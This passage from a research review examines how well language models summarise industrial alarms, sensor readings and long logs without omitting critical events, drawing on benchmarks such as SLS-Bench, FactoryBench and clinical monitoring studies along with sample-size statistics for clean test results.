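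Omissions are harder to detect in real use, because there is no complete version of the note to compare against. When judging single notes, the best of the designs that gave scores flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the complete ones, so the two rates hardly differed. Asking the judge eight times, rewording its instructions or using software to optimise them did not produce a usable detector.

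*AbsenceBench* (2025) found a similar weakness outside medicine when it tested whether models could identify which parts of a text had been removed. Models did worse when fewer parts were missing, which suggests they could miss a single critical alarm omitted from a summary. They did much better when a placeholder marked each gap, probably because a model's attention mechanism links pieces of text to each other and a gap contains no text to link to. But an evaluator can't insert placeholders without already knowing what is missing.

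Replacing one open question with many closed ones helped with the clinical notes. A model first listed the facts in the transcript without seeing the note, then checked the note for each fact. This caught 24.6% of the notes that had an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete ones. A single prompt that told the judge to follow the same procedure, and allowed it to reason, caught 36.9% with 6.2% false alarms, which is better but still misses almost two thirds. The eight original designs ran without extended reasoning, to match what companies typically pay for, so stronger settings might narrow the gap. A judge from Google's Gemini family, which always reasons before it answers, found about 20% of the omissions on single notes with few false alarms.

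For alarms, the first half of that procedure takes almost no work, because the control system already holds the list. Someone still has to decide which entries belong in a summary. Where no rules exist, past summaries can guide the choice, as they do in *OmitEHR*. In a blinded review of 25 hospital admissions, two doctors confirmed an average of 5.6 meaningful omissions per summary among those *OmitEHR* had flagged, compared with 3.3 for a pipeline built on language models.

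### REFLEX, a judge for log summaries

Reference summaries for logs are rare, so a way to judge summaries without them would be valuable. *REFLEX* (Mudgal, 2025) proposes giving a language model the log and the summary, with no examples, and having it rate qualities such as relevance, informativeness and coherence. The test data are groups of about 20 log lines from six computer systems.

The paper's scores, however, are embedding scores and do not come from such a judge. According to its method section, the evaluation engine turns the model's summary and a reference summary into embeddings and calculates how similar they are. Mudgal describes the references as human-written in one place and machine-generated in another. Mudgal also gives the size of the test as 100 groups of lines in one section and 50 log entries in a later one.

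REFLEX's scores also fit poorly with Mudgal's own reading of the summaries. Mudgal finds that GPT-4 understands the logs best and that Flan-T5, a much smaller model, sometimes omits critical events. In one example, a database connection timed out and the system retried. GPT-4 reported both events, while Flan-T5 wrote only that something had timed out after 30 seconds. Yet Flan-T5 scores higher than GPT-4 on three of the six systems, including 0.70 against 0.60 on the logs of a high-performance computing cluster. Mudgal states that the scores correlate strongly with human judgement but gives no correlation figures.

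The idea is still sound, but REFLEX is useful mainly as a description of what a log judge might do, and it does not yet show that one works. Ratings of relevance and coherence would not be enough either, since the clinical results suggest that a judge with the full log would still miss many omissions unless it checked the events one by one.

### Judges compared with a human annotator

Priyanka and colleagues provide better evidence, from records that resemble a very short alarm list. The records are knowledge graphs, which store each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. One K-101 entry could be "K-101, lubricating-oil pressure, 1.1 bar". The researchers had models turn graphs of one to seven triples into text, then gave each graph and its text to two judge models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash. For omissions, the judges answered one yes-or-no question per triple. For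 faithfulness, they answered three questions about the whole text: whether the graph supports every fact, whether names and values are right, and whether relations are right.

To test the judges, one author annotated the texts that two models had written for the same 110 graphs. The models were T5-large, an older model that the researchers had trained on this task, and Nemotron-3-Ultra, a recent general model given instructions and three examples.

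| Problem found by the annotator | Outputs affected | Found by the judges |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted triple, T5-large | 11 | DeepSeek 10, GLM 9 |
| Omitted triple, Nemotron | 1 | both |
| Wrong name, value or relation, T5-large | 10 | DeepSeek 10, GLM 8 |
| Unsupported elaboration, both models | 12 | 1 |

The judges named the same missing triples as the annotator. DeepSeek also flagged six other T5-large outputs for omission, and GLM flagged four. In most of these, the text had included the fact but got it wrong or left out a qualifier. An operator would want to know about many of these errors too.

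These results look like the reverse of the clinical ones, where judges easily found additions but almost no omissions. The form of the question probably explains most of the difference for omissions. The judges of the graphs had to confirm each fact separately in a text of a few sentences, while the clinical judges had a long note and an open question. The additions were also of a different kind. Unsupported elaborations are plausible details that the graph does not contain, and a judge trained on much the same kind of text as the writer may find them just as natural. The judge also has no list to work through when a single question covers "every fact stated in the text".

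The invented dust on K-101 is this sort of elaboration. A judge might well accept the sentence, because dust is a common reason for a high pressure drop across a filter and the sentence contradicts nothing.

The study is small, and its figures probably overstate how well the judges detect errors. A second author settled disputed cases after reading the judges' explanations, which may have drawn the final labels towards the judges' view. Errors that both the annotator and the judges missed aren't counted, so Priyanka and colleagues treat the detection rates as upper limits. The two judges also disagreed on many individual outputs, especially those of the stronger models. Seven triples is also far less data than 275 alarms.

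### How many clean reports are enough?

Suppose an evaluator checks 200 reports and finds no failure. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If each report fails independently with probability *p*, the chance that all *n* reports pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By the usual convention, an evaluator rules out any rate that would make a clean result less than 5% likely. The highest rate that remains possible is the solution of:

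*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)*

For 200 reports, this gives 1.49%. Dividing 3 by the number of reports gives a quick approximation of 1.5%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same calculation to safety tests of AI models and credits it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. At a rate of 1.5%, a service that writes one report an hour would have about 131 failures among the 8,760 reports it writes in a year.

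The last column of the table shows how long an evaluator would have to wait for enough cases if a real critical event happened once a month.

| Clean cases, no failures | Failure rate still possible (95% confidence) | Wait at one case a month |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 4 months |
| 10 | 26% | 10 months |
| 200 | 1.5% | 17 years |
| 299 | 1% | 25 years |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 250 years |

Showing that the failure rate is below 0.1% takes 2,995 cases if none fail, but about 4,740 if one does. Testing several kinds of critical signal also requires more cases. An evaluator who wants 95% confidence in five limits at once can require 99% for each, which takes about 4,600 cases per kind with no failures.

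The formula also assumes that the cases are independent. Lonkar warns against treating pages from one bank statement as separate trials, and the same mistake is easy to make with alarm summaries. A service that writes a summary every minute produces 3,000 of them in 50 hours, but consecutive summaries describe mostly the same alarms. If all of them come from two calm days, they provide very little evidence of how faithful summaries would be during an alarm flood.

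The result is weaker still if the judge misses omissions. If it finds only 36.9% of them, as the better clinical method did, then 3,000 reports without a single flag rule out only rates above about 0.27%, not 0.1%. At that judge's false-alarm rate of 6.2%, people would also have to check about 186 false flags. Kaur makes the related point that when a test for rare harms can't be made any larger, better detection allows it to find rarer ones.

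### Seeded faults

How well a test measures omission depends on how many critical signals it contains, not how many reports. If only four of the 200 clean reports had a critical signal to convey, the result would still be consistent with the model missing as many as 53% of such signals. Waiting for more critical signals to occur is not practical at most plants.

Evaluators therefore put a known critical signal into a record, which is called seeding a fault, and check whether the summary conveys it. The false 10 °C at Argonne and the ten faults in the ARGUS tests were both seeded. Introducing a fault into the equipment or a sensor tests the whole chain, including detection and filtering, but it is slow and sometimes dangerous. Editing a stored record tests only the steps after recording, but a computer can do it thousands of times. Because the evaluator knows the answer in advance, ordinary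 code can often check for the alarm's name and value, so the evaluator doesn't have to rely on a judge for the most important question.

Realistic seeds are hard to make. In the clinical benchmark, only 71 of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact from a note passed the checks, mostly because the fact survived somewhere else or the note no longer read naturally. Machine faults leave several traces too. Low oil pressure on K-101 should start the standby pump and, before long, heat the bearing. A record with only the pressure alarm might indicate a faulty pressure sensor, so a model could reasonably treat it as suspect.

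Each seeded record also needs an otherwise identical record without the fault, because a model that always reported low oil pressure would pass without one. The faults should vary in type, timing and the amount of routine noise around them, since 3,000 copies of one alarm in one setting test little more than a single copy would. Even a varied set covers only the faults its designers thought of. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) describes the same problem in reliability engineering, where many kinds of failure never appear in the data and the simplest estimate gives each a probability of zero.

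Seeding makes critical events far more common in the test than in the plant, so the evaluator has to correct for that when estimating the overall omission rate. Suppose a model misses 4% of seeded critical signals, and one real report in 500 contains such a signal. The model would then omit a critical signal from 0.008% of all summaries, or 1 in 12,500. An operator with a failing bearing needs the 4% figure, because it estimates how often the summary omits a critical signal when one is present.

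## How often do summaries of sensor readings miss abnormal events?

In the most direct test so far, language models left out more than half of the abnormal events in a day's sensor readings, and nearly all when given only raw numbers. The readings came from patients rather than machines, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. The test probably included only about 50 events, so these proportions are rough. Tests on industrial robots also found that models read sensor data poorly, although the models were answering questions rather than writing summaries.

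### Home monitoring of people with dementia

*Benchmarking LLM Summaries of Multimodal Clinical Time Series for Remote Monitoring* (Shukla, Yuan and colleagues, March 2026) uses 2,803 days of readings from the homes of 56 people with dementia in Britain and sets aside 100 of those days for testing. *TIHM* (Palermo, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes how the readings were collected. Motion and door sensors recorded movement around the house, and mats recorded some participants' sleep every minute. Participants also measured their own blood pressure, heart rate and temperature, mostly once a day.

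The benchmark counts an abnormal event when heart rate is outside 50–90 beats per minute, systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two figures) is outside 90–140 mmHg, diastolic pressure is outside 60–90 mmHg, or temperature is outside 35.0–37.5 °C. It also counts a duration event if the value stays out of range for at least 30 minutes.

Four open models, with 3 to 27 billion parameters, summarised each day's raw sensor readings, which were given to them as text. They also worked from the mean, minimum, maximum and spread of each measurement, with abnormal values flagged. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model from Google, worked from plots marked with the normal limits.

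| Input | Model | Abnormal events reported | Duration events reported | Clarity (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw numbers | Llama-3.2-3B | 0% | 0% | 3.27 |
| | Llama-3-8B | 0% | 0% | 4.00 |
| | Gemma-3-12B | 0% | 0% | 1.70 |
| | Gemma-3-27B | 2.1% | 0% | 1.44 |
| Statistics | Llama-3.2-3B | 18.8% | 0% | 3.38 |
| | Llama-3-8B | 33.3% | 40% | 4.00 |
| | Gemma-3-12B | 27.1% | 20% | 1.87 |
| | Gemma-3-27B | 36.7% | 60% | 1.79 |
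| Plots | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45.7% | 100% | 2.71 |

Llama-3-8B got the top clarity rating both when it reported none of the events and when it reported a third of them. Gemini reported the most events but scored lowest on AlignScore, one of the two automatic consistency measures.

The results with statistics are more worrying than the zeros because the models only had to report the events they were given, not find them in a long list of numbers. The input contained the peak values and flagged the abnormal ones, and the prompt listed the normal ranges. The best of the four models still left out 63% of the events.

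Even when a summary reports an event, it can get the details badly wrong. One day in June 2019, a patient's systolic pressure reached 188 at 14:36 and was still 178 at 17:55. The summary gave a peak of 150 and placed the episode between 13:00 and 13:30. The matching rule ignores figures and times, so it would count an understated report like this one as a match.

Shukla and colleagues do not report how often the summaries invented an event, so a model that called every reading abnormal would have ranked first.

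### Plots, prompts and a stronger model

Gemini's 45.7% doesn't show that plots work better than statistics, because the model changed along with the input. The Gemma models can read images, so testing them on the same plots would have been a simple check. Gemini also had an easier task, because each plot showed only one vital sign and the prompt specified the exact wording that the scoring rule checks for, such as "Abnormally High".

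The prompt for raw numbers, by contrast, gave no normal ranges, asked for trends and spikes, and told the model not to add anything absent from the data. A model that wrote "systolic pressure was 177" would have followed its instructions and scored nothing. Some of the improvement from raw numbers to statistics must therefore come from the prompt. The prompt can't explain all of it, because one summary called 177 normal, and the lack of a range doesn't justify that error.

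The number of events is another weakness. The paper doesn't state it, but 2.1%, 18.8%, 27.1% and 33.3% match 1, 9, 13 and 16 events out of 48. The other two figures, 36.7% and 45.7%, don't quite fit, so the scoring may have differed slightly between models. If there were about 48 events, Gemini reported only about four more than Gemma-3-27B, which could easily be chance, although Llama-3-8B's rise from none to 16 could not be.

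The duration scores differ in steps of 20 points, which suggests there were five events. Gemini's perfect score would then be five out of five, which doesn't rule out a miss rate as high as 45%. Sustained events are bound to be rare if most people measure their blood pressure once a day. They are also uncertain, because the pressure between readings is unknown. The patient with the reading of 188, for example, had no other listed reading until 17:18.

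Not every event in the benchmark is a critical signal. Palermo and colleagues describe a monitoring service that raised an alert only when systolic pressure went above 190 or below 80, so neither 177 nor 188 would have triggered one. The service's range for heart rate was 55 to 100, so a reading of 52 would have triggered an alert even though the benchmark counts it as normal. The results therefore don't show whether the models left out mostly mild cases or mostly serious ones.

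### Why raw readings are hard for a language model

Suppose the control system records K-101's bearing temperature once a minute, or 1,440 times a day, and the limit is 100 °C. To write "above 100 °C from 14:10 to 14:55", a model has to compare every reading with the limit, find where the run starts and ends, check that no reading in between fell below the limit, and subtract the times. A few lines of code can do this exactly, but a language model has to do it while predicting text, so it either writes out the steps, which can take thousands of tokens, or estimates.

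When a model works through readings step by step in writing, it often fails because it reaches its token limit. Rechtorík, Dušek and Kasner (2026), in *Can LLM Coding Agents Reason About Time Series?*, gave models multiple-choice questions about series of readings. On one set of questions, the open model gpt-oss-120b used 3.3 times as many tokens when it worked from raw numbers as when it could write code. The token limit cut off 26.8% of its answers from raw numbers and 4.2% of those with code. In one case, the model started going through the values to find the size of a cycle, wrote that this was "getting repetitive", and reached the limit without giving an answer.

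Industrial data can be far longer. One of the robot arms in *FactoryBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand industrial robots, takes 125 readings a second, and the dataset covers more than 100 channels. At three tokens per reading, 100 channels recorded at that rate would fill a million-token context in under half a minute.

Models can also fail to match values to the right times. In *CaTS-Bench*, Zhou, Yashwante and colleagues (2025) gave models a series with its start time and asked for the value at a later time. On long series, most accuracies were between 20% and 35%, which is close to guessing. With only six values, GPT-5.1 was right 46.7% of the time from text and 58.7% from a plot. The researchers had deliberately made the test harder by removing questions that another model answered correctly. Still, a summary that gives the right peak at the wrong time could send an engineer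 to the wrong part of the log.

Models do better at values they can copy than at values they have to calculate. Feng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Perception from Description*, scored answers from 0 to 1 by how close they were to the true figure. GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, averaged 0.59 on questions about the level or spread of a single channel, such as its median, but only 0.15 on trends, cycles and counts, and 0.20 on relations between channels. It had no tools, and its step-by-step reasoning was switched off.

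A model can't identify abnormal readings from the numbers alone. Its training text probably includes the normal range for blood pressure thousands of times, but almost certainly not the limit for K-101's bearing, which depends on the machine, the oil and the manufacturer.

### Peaks in short series, patterns in long ones

Zhou and colleagues also tested free-text descriptions, using 1,746 short series, averaging 27 values each, on subjects such as crime, road injuries and retail sales. When GPT-5.1 stated a maximum or minimum, it was within 5% of the true figure at least 99.9% of the time, so recent models can read a peak from a short list very reliably. GPT-5.1 was right 52% of the time for the standard deviation, which it would have to calculate.

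But this accuracy score ignores omissions. In a separate check of about 1,300 descriptions written by Idefics 2, a small open model well behind current ones, only 55.5% mentioned a peak. Further training on good examples raised that to 84.7%.

The same study gives a reason to doubt that plots help by themselves. Removing the plot usually made little difference to the descriptions, but printing the values on it made a much larger one, so the models seem to have read the printed numbers and largely ignored the line. Shukla and colleagues marked the normal limits on their plots, and Gemini may have relied on those labels. This is a guess, because Gemini wasn't among the models in the plot tests.

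Feng and colleagues used data closer to machine readings. Their 2,000 test series, half of them with several channels, come from a collection that includes the loads and oil temperatures of electrical transformers. Each prompt listed 16 properties, such as the number of anomalies or how closely the channels move together. The researchers used fixed rules to extract the figures from each description and compare them with computed values.

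Each stated figure is scored by how close it is to the true one. Precision here is the average score, and recall is the total score divided by the number of properties in the prompt that could be computed for that series. GPT-5.4-nano had a precision of 0.27 and a recall of 0.10. CGTime, a model the researchers trained on computed statistics, did best, with a precision of 0.40 and a recall of 0.19.

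These recall figures are very low, but they are not rates of missed events. The prompt instructed models to include the useful figures and not to list every statistic, so a good description could leave several out. Many of the properties are also too technical for an operator to care about. The precision figures are harder to excuse, because a model can leave out a number when it is uncertain.

In one example, GPT-5.4-nano described a stable five-channel system as having frequent structural changes and a raised risk of anomalies. An engineer who believed this would have looked for a fault that didn't exist. CGTime described the same system correctly, but it scored only 0.14 on simple levels, far below GPT-5.4-nano. A model trained for sensor data can therefore still be the wrong choice for reporting a bearing's temperature.

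### From patients to machines

The dementia benchmark defines events much as a plant defines alarms, with a limit and a minimum duration. Its results from statistics probably carry over best to machines, since a model that omits a flagged blood pressure could also omit a flagged oil pressure. The near-zero results from raw numbers matter less for ordinary alarms, because a control system has already compared each reading with its limit. They matter more for faults that no alarm covers, where someone might hope a model will notice a pattern in the readings.

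*FactoryBench* tests this on recordings from real robots that moved parts, drove screws and inserted pegs, some with faults the researchers had introduced. On questions about what the machine was doing, a robotics expert scored 0.96, the best of six models scored 0.71, and the other five scored between 0.35 and 0.52. The expert could use software and the models could not, which somewhat exaggerates the gap, but the expert's score shows that the answers were in the data.

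Another 143 questions required the models to decide from a recording whether anything was wrong, what the cause was and how to fix it. GPT-5.1, the best of the six models at such decisions, did fairly well on violent faults, averaging 0.67 out of 1 when the robot hit a rigid object. It scored zero on a missing screw, an unstable mounting platform and several other faults that cause no sudden change in force or speed. It also recognised only 14% of the normal recordings as normal.

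GPT-5.1 could score zero on a fault either by missing it or by detecting a problem but naming the wrong cause. The questions were spread evenly over at least 11 causes, so each of these figures is based on 13 questions or fewer. Even so, the results are bad for an operator, because the model raises false alarms on healthy machines and fails to identify quiet faults, which are the ones a person is also most likely to miss. The faults in the test were sudden and separate. Real industrial faults may be even harder to identify, since many develop gradually or occur together.

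For one open model, the researchers also examined the internal activations, the numbers that the network computes as it processes its input. A simple classifier could detect from the activations whether a fault was present, with a score of 0.83, even where the model's own answers were worse than chance. The activations therefore contained some of the information missing from the answers. The type of fault was much harder to recover, so better prompting alone would probably not fix the diagnoses.

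### Letting the model write code

An obvious remedy is to let the model write code, which can calculate exactly. Across the two open models that Rechtorík and colleagues tested, accuracy was 59% with raw numbers, 63% with code, and 69% with both.

Code helped most where the answer required a statistical calculation. But on outliers, the models scored 74.0% from raw numbers and 64.8% with code alone, and raw numbers also did slightly better on anomalies and abrupt changes. If a model writes code to compute only the average and the trend, a single strange reading may never appear in the output, though it may stand out in the raw numbers. This is a good reason to give a model both raw numbers and code for monitoring.

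Models also rely too much on their own programs. In about a quarter of the answers with code alone, the approach was reasonable but the specific method or threshold was wrong, and the models nearly always misinterpreted the result as well. In one case, syntax errors kept the code from running, so the model based its answer on the assumption that two series were positively correlated. An operator who saw only the answer couldn't have known that no calculation supported it.

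*CaTS-Bench* seems to offer stronger evidence that writing code helps. The open model QwenVL gave the correct mean 49.6% of the time when it wrote the description directly, and 98.5% of the time when it wrote a program to produce the description. But the version that wrote programs had 32 billion parameters and the other had 7 billion, so model size may account for some of the gain.

On the robot data, GPT-5.1 with a Python tool scored about 20 points higher on the questions about the machine's state where it used the tool. Its overall score didn't improve, partly because it also had a forecasting tool and often copied that tool's predictions without checking them. None of these studies tested the strongest models now available, which write much better code, so current systems may well do better.

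Better code doesn't help if the model enters the wrong readings. *LOCA-bench* (2026), which tests models on long tasks with tools, includes a task to find factory readings outside their normal range. In one run, the model retrieved the correct readings for machine M006 from a database, then typed different ones into its program. The resulting file listed a vibration of 2.46, above the normal range of 0.5 to 2.0, although the real reading was within that range. An operator who saw this precise figure next to its limits would have had no reason to doubt it.

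## What gets lost when models summarise long logs and alert streams?

In a 2026 test on 90 simulated software incidents, the best models usually worked out what had gone wrong but were weaker on the order of events and the supporting evidence. The researchers did not count the critical signals each summary omitted, and neither did those who studied the tools at Volvo Cars and Company-X. What gets lost therefore has to be inferred partly from how the tools work, because each method tends to lose a different kind of signal.

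Good tests of log summaries are rare because most researchers have worked on other problems. Ma and colleagues sorted 145 papers by task, and about two thirds of the entries concern anomaly detection or parsing (separating the fixed parts of log lines from the variable parts). In the two earlier benchmarks for log summaries that Iakovlev and colleagues list, a model summarised at most 20 lines at a time, but a tester at Volvo may have a log of several hundred megabytes.

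### Splitting a log and merging the summaries

The simplest way to handle a log that exceeds a model's context is to cut it into chunks, then have the model summarise each one and merge the summaries. *From Logs to Lessons* (Ekström, Rhedin Stam and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool at Volvo Cars that works this way, using GPT-4o to help testers find out why a vehicle's software failed a test.

The tool strips unneeded characters from the log and divides it into logging sessions. It then packs as many whole sessions into each chunk as the context allows. Separate copies of the model summarise the chunks at the same time, each without access to the others. Finally, the model receives all the chunk summaries in one prompt and writes a single summary with suggestions for the tester. In the published example, two of the car's computers had each logged the same failed connection 32 times, and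 the summary gave the error, the count and a likely network fault.

The tool probably discards much of a long log before the model receives it. The largest log in the study was 727 MB. At four characters per token, that is about 180 million tokens, or 1,400 times GPT-4o's context. Even 100-word summaries of 1,400 chunks would not fit into the final prompt, so the cleaning step must shrink such a log considerably. It appears to do this partly by merging repeats, because each entry in the prompt has an index, a count, a message type and the message. Entries have no separate field for the time, so the prompt doesn't show whether an error occurred 32 times in a second or once a minute for half an hour, which could point to different faults.

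The merge prompt creates a more serious problem because it favours points that recur across chunks. Its first instruction is to identify what the chunk summaries have in common, which "will be the backbone of the final summary". Only then does it include an instruction to look for information unique to one chunk, which "could be important". This suits a fault that affects the whole log, such as the failed connection. But these instructions make a harmless warning that appears in every chunk part of the backbone and reduce a single line about low oil pressure to a detail at best.

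In alarm systems, the most important alarms are usually the rarest, so the prompt favours the wrong signals. The problem is worse in Volvo's logs because testers often run the software with parts of the vehicle simulated or missing, which produces many errors that they expect and ignore. One tester said that messages labelled "fatal" are often not fatal, and that the tool treats each message as "more or less equal to everything else".

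Splitting the log can also separate a cause from its effect. Suppose the standby oil pump on compressor K-101 starts in chunk 3 and the bearing overheats in chunk 40. If nothing else in chunk 3 looks wrong, the model is likely to treat the pump start as routine and leave it out of that chunk's summary. When the model later merges the summaries, they include the overheated bearing but not the pump start that would help explain it, and the model can't go back to the log.

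### How small losses add up

Suppose that each of the two stages keeps any given critical line 95% of the time, and that the losses are independent. A line then reaches the final summary with a probability of 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. If the log contains ten such lines, the chance that all of them survive is:

*(0.95 × 0.95)¹⁰ = 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36*

The table gives the same calculation for other rates. A third stage is needed when even the chunk summaries do not fit into one prompt.

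| Kept at each stage | One line survives two stages | All ten survive two stages | All ten survive three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81% | 12% | 4% |
| 95% | 90% | 36% | 21% |
| 99% | 98% | 82% | 74% |
| 99.9% | 99.8% | 98% | 97% |

These rates are made up, and Ekström's team did not measure the real ones. Real losses are also unlikely to be independent, because a model that omits a type of message in one place will probably omit it elsewhere. In the extreme case, the ten lines would all survive or all disappear together, so the operator would get all ten 90% of the time and none 10% of the time. The average loss would be about one line in ten, the same as with independent losses.

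A summary is less likely to omit a critical message that appears in several chunks of the log. If the message appears in three chunks and each chunk summary has an independent 5% chance of omitting it, all three will omit it in only 1 in 8,000 cases. Chunk-and-merge is therefore fairly safe for a fault that keeps producing messages, and weakest for one that produces a single line.

### Carrying a summary forward

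A model can instead work through the log in order and update one summary as it goes. Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, use this method in a test of security investigations. When the output of an analysis tool exceeds a limit, such as 64,000 tokens, their software splits it into segments. The model summarises the first segment, then receives the latest summary with each later segment and updates it. It can connect an early cause with a later effect if the cause is still in the summary.

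However, the earliest signs of a fault are the most likely to be lost. If a log has five segments and a line has a 95% chance of surviving each step, a line in the first segment has to survive all five steps and does so only 77% of the time, compared with 95% for a line in the last segment.

The test has 229 questions about 25 incidents, including ransomware attacks and compromised servers. It indicates whether the summaries kept what the models needed to answer the questions, but it does not count omissions. The table shows the average share of questions answered correctly per incident.

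| Data | GPT-5, with summaries | GPT-5, without | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with summaries | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer memory | 76% | 65% | 70% | 54% |
| Network traffic | 88% | 82% | 69% | 48% |
| Malicious files | 76% | 77% | 69% | 56% |
| Emails, logs and other | 80% | 81% | 81% | 49% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained most, partly because it ran out of context in seven incidents when it had no summaries. GPT-5 never ran out of context, but it still did better with summaries on memory and network data, which produce very long outputs. There were only seven or eight incidents of each kind, so chance may explain some of GPT-5's gain. Even so, the summaries seem to have removed more distracting material than useful evidence.

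This result may not carry over to an operator's summary, because the summariser in the test received the investigator's question, which narrowed what it had to find. When Jajodia and colleagues gave GPT-5 all of an incident's questions at once, its score on network data fell from 88% to 75%. An open request to summarise a log is probably closer to asking all the questions at once than to asking a single narrow one.

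Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the best of the 11 models, averaged 82% per incident but answered every question correctly in only 8 of the 25 incidents. With nine questions per incident, independent errors would have left about four incidents fully correct. The errors instead clustered in the same incidents, partly because one wrong answer often led to wrong answers on later questions that depended on it.

Frequency misled the weaker models, much as it can in Volvo's merge prompt. When asked to find an attacker, they chose the address that had sent the most packets of data. Stronger models looked for the pattern of a port scan, in which one computer tries many possible entry points on another.

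### Letting the model query the log

The other main method leaves the log in a file and gives the model a programming tool to search, filter and count. A model that chooses each action after seeing the result of the last one is called an agent. Iakovlev and colleagues examined ten runs of such an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The agent first checked the file's layout, time span, services and errors, and counted messages per minute to find when the system's behaviour changed. These checks took about 30% of the steps. It then followed individual requests from one service to the next, built a timeline for each service, and compared the phases of the incident.

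Code can process every line, but the model reads only what the code returns. In a smaller test with a limit of 50 queries, GPT-5.4 made about 36 queries per log. Each returned an average of 3,570 characters, for a total of 127,000 per log. If a log has 56,000 lines of 150 characters, the model read about 1.5% of the text.

An agent misses a line when none of its queries returns it. One of the simulated incidents is based on a 2016 outage at Buildkite, a company that runs automated software tests for other firms. Near the end of the incident's 43,368-line log, engineers change the settings of a program that manages database connections. An engineer who wants to know why the service recovered needs to see this change, but it appears in a single line marked INFO, the label for routine messages. A search for warnings and errors would not return that line, and a list of the most frequent messages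 would put it near the bottom.

Allowing more queries helps only up to a point. On a sample of 30 logs, GPT-5.4 scored 0.58 out of 1 with five queries, 0.70 with 25 and 0.71 with 50. Some models also stop early. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, on its lowest effort setting, used about 11 of its 50 queries.

### Results on 90 simulated incidents

These runs come from SLS-Bench, which tests whether a model can turn a long log into an incident report. The researchers started with 289 of engineers' public reports on outages and had a model select the 90 most suitable. For each report, GPT-5.2 filled in a plausible system and timeline, then wrote a program to generate the log and a reference summary of about 2,400 words. GPT-5.2 also checked each item until it passed ten times in a row. These checks caught 98% of the errors that the researchers planted in accepted items.

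The logs average 56,000 lines and cover up to an hour. Every model received the same instructions to describe the system, divide the log into phases, and give a diagnosis with its evidence and degree of certainty. Two LLM judges, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then compared each report with the reference and chose one of five grades from 0 to 1. A "good match", worth 0.75, recovers the incident reliably with only minor flaws. The score is the average of the two judges' grades.

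| Model and effort setting | Score | Cost per log | Minutes per log |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 0.73 | $2.19 | 9.5 |
| GPT-5.4, medium | 0.73 | $1.56 | 6.9 |
| GPT-5.4, low | 0.67 | $0.85 | 3.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, high | 0.61 | $1.91 | 9.9 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, high | 0.61 | $0.37 | 5.2 |
| GLM-5, the best open model | 0.49 | $0.59 | 7.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.27 | $0.25 | 11.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.06 | $0.02 | 5.1 |

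None of the 14 models reached an average score of 0.75. The best reports took about seven minutes to produce, which is acceptable after an incident but slow during one. At Milford Haven, producing one would have taken most of the last 11 minutes before the explosion, and the report would have left out every alarm that arrived after the model loaded the log.

The judges also graded seven aspects of each report separately. The best models scored close to the maximum of 1 for diagnosis (the main chain of faults). Grades for the progression of the incident and the supporting evidence mostly levelled off between 0.7 and 0.8. In the GPT-5.4 reports with the weakest evidence, the researchers found that the model had mainly omitted or misread critical evidence that the reference relied on.

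A report can name the original fault correctly and still mislead an operator by leaving out what is blocking recovery. In the Buildkite incident, an overloaded database brought down the website. Replacement servers then failed to start, because each had to fetch its software version from the same website. An operator told only about the database might respond by adding more servers, which would also fail to start.

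The judges graded whole aspects rather than counting events, so a score of 0.73 does not mean that the reports contained 73% of the critical signals.

### How far the scores can be trusted

When judging 50 sample reports with known grades, GPT-5.2 chose the right grade 90% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only 62%. GPT-5.2 sometimes penalised harmless extra details, while Sonnet more often missed real errors, so their errors partly cancel out. The judges still ranked the models in almost the same order. When the researchers changed the meaning of the reference summaries but kept most of the wording, the average score was only 0.17, so the judges were not just matching words.

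The LLM judges may have scored the strongest models too low. A human evaluator with access to the logs graded 25 reports and gave GPT-5.4 an average of 0.95 on five incidents where the LLM judges gave it 0.63. The evaluator used a shorter, more lenient set of rules, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

Invented details are a bigger gap, because the judges never receive the log. Their instructions allow extra figures if they fit the reference and are supported by the report's own observations. If a model invented a count of 420 failed connections and listed it as evidence, the judges could not check it. The benchmark is therefore much better at detecting omissions than false details that fit the reference.

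The simulated logs are also simpler than many real ones. They include only the part of the system involved in the incident and average 27 message types, while a collection of real Mac logs that the researchers used for comparison has 626. Every simulated log contains an incident, and the researchers instruct the model to find one, so the test can't measure how often a model would report a fault in a healthy system.

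The high marks for diagnosis may not carry over to real data. The researchers also ran GPT-5.4, at its lowest effort setting, on 51 problems from *OpenRCA*, a benchmark of records from real production systems. It fully identified the failure in only 14% of them, although it scored 0.67 on the simulated logs at the same setting. The tasks differ, because *OpenRCA* requires the exact time, component and reason and gives no credit for a good narrative. Newer models have since replaced those used in both tests and may well do better.

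### Removing alerts before the model reads them

An agent that takes seven minutes per log could not keep up with an alert stream that must be summarised every minute. AlertGuardian, the system at Company-X, therefore uses a smaller, faster model to discard about 95% of the alerts before a language model reads the rest.

The filter scores each alert from 0 to 1 for its association with an artificial alert that represents noise, and discards any that scores 0.7 or more. Under this rule, raising the threshold to 0.9 would discard fewer alerts, but Yu and colleagues write that a higher threshold removes more and risks losing critical ones. An engineer who lowered the threshold to avoid losing critical alerts would make the filter discard more.

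The filter also overrides many severity labels. On the gaming platform, about 15% of alerts are labelled as severe, but the filter keeps only 4.9% of all alerts, so it must discard at least two thirds of the severe ones. This may be justified, since the usual benchmark is that about 5% of alarms should be high priority, but it means engineers can't assume that every alert labelled as severe will reach them.

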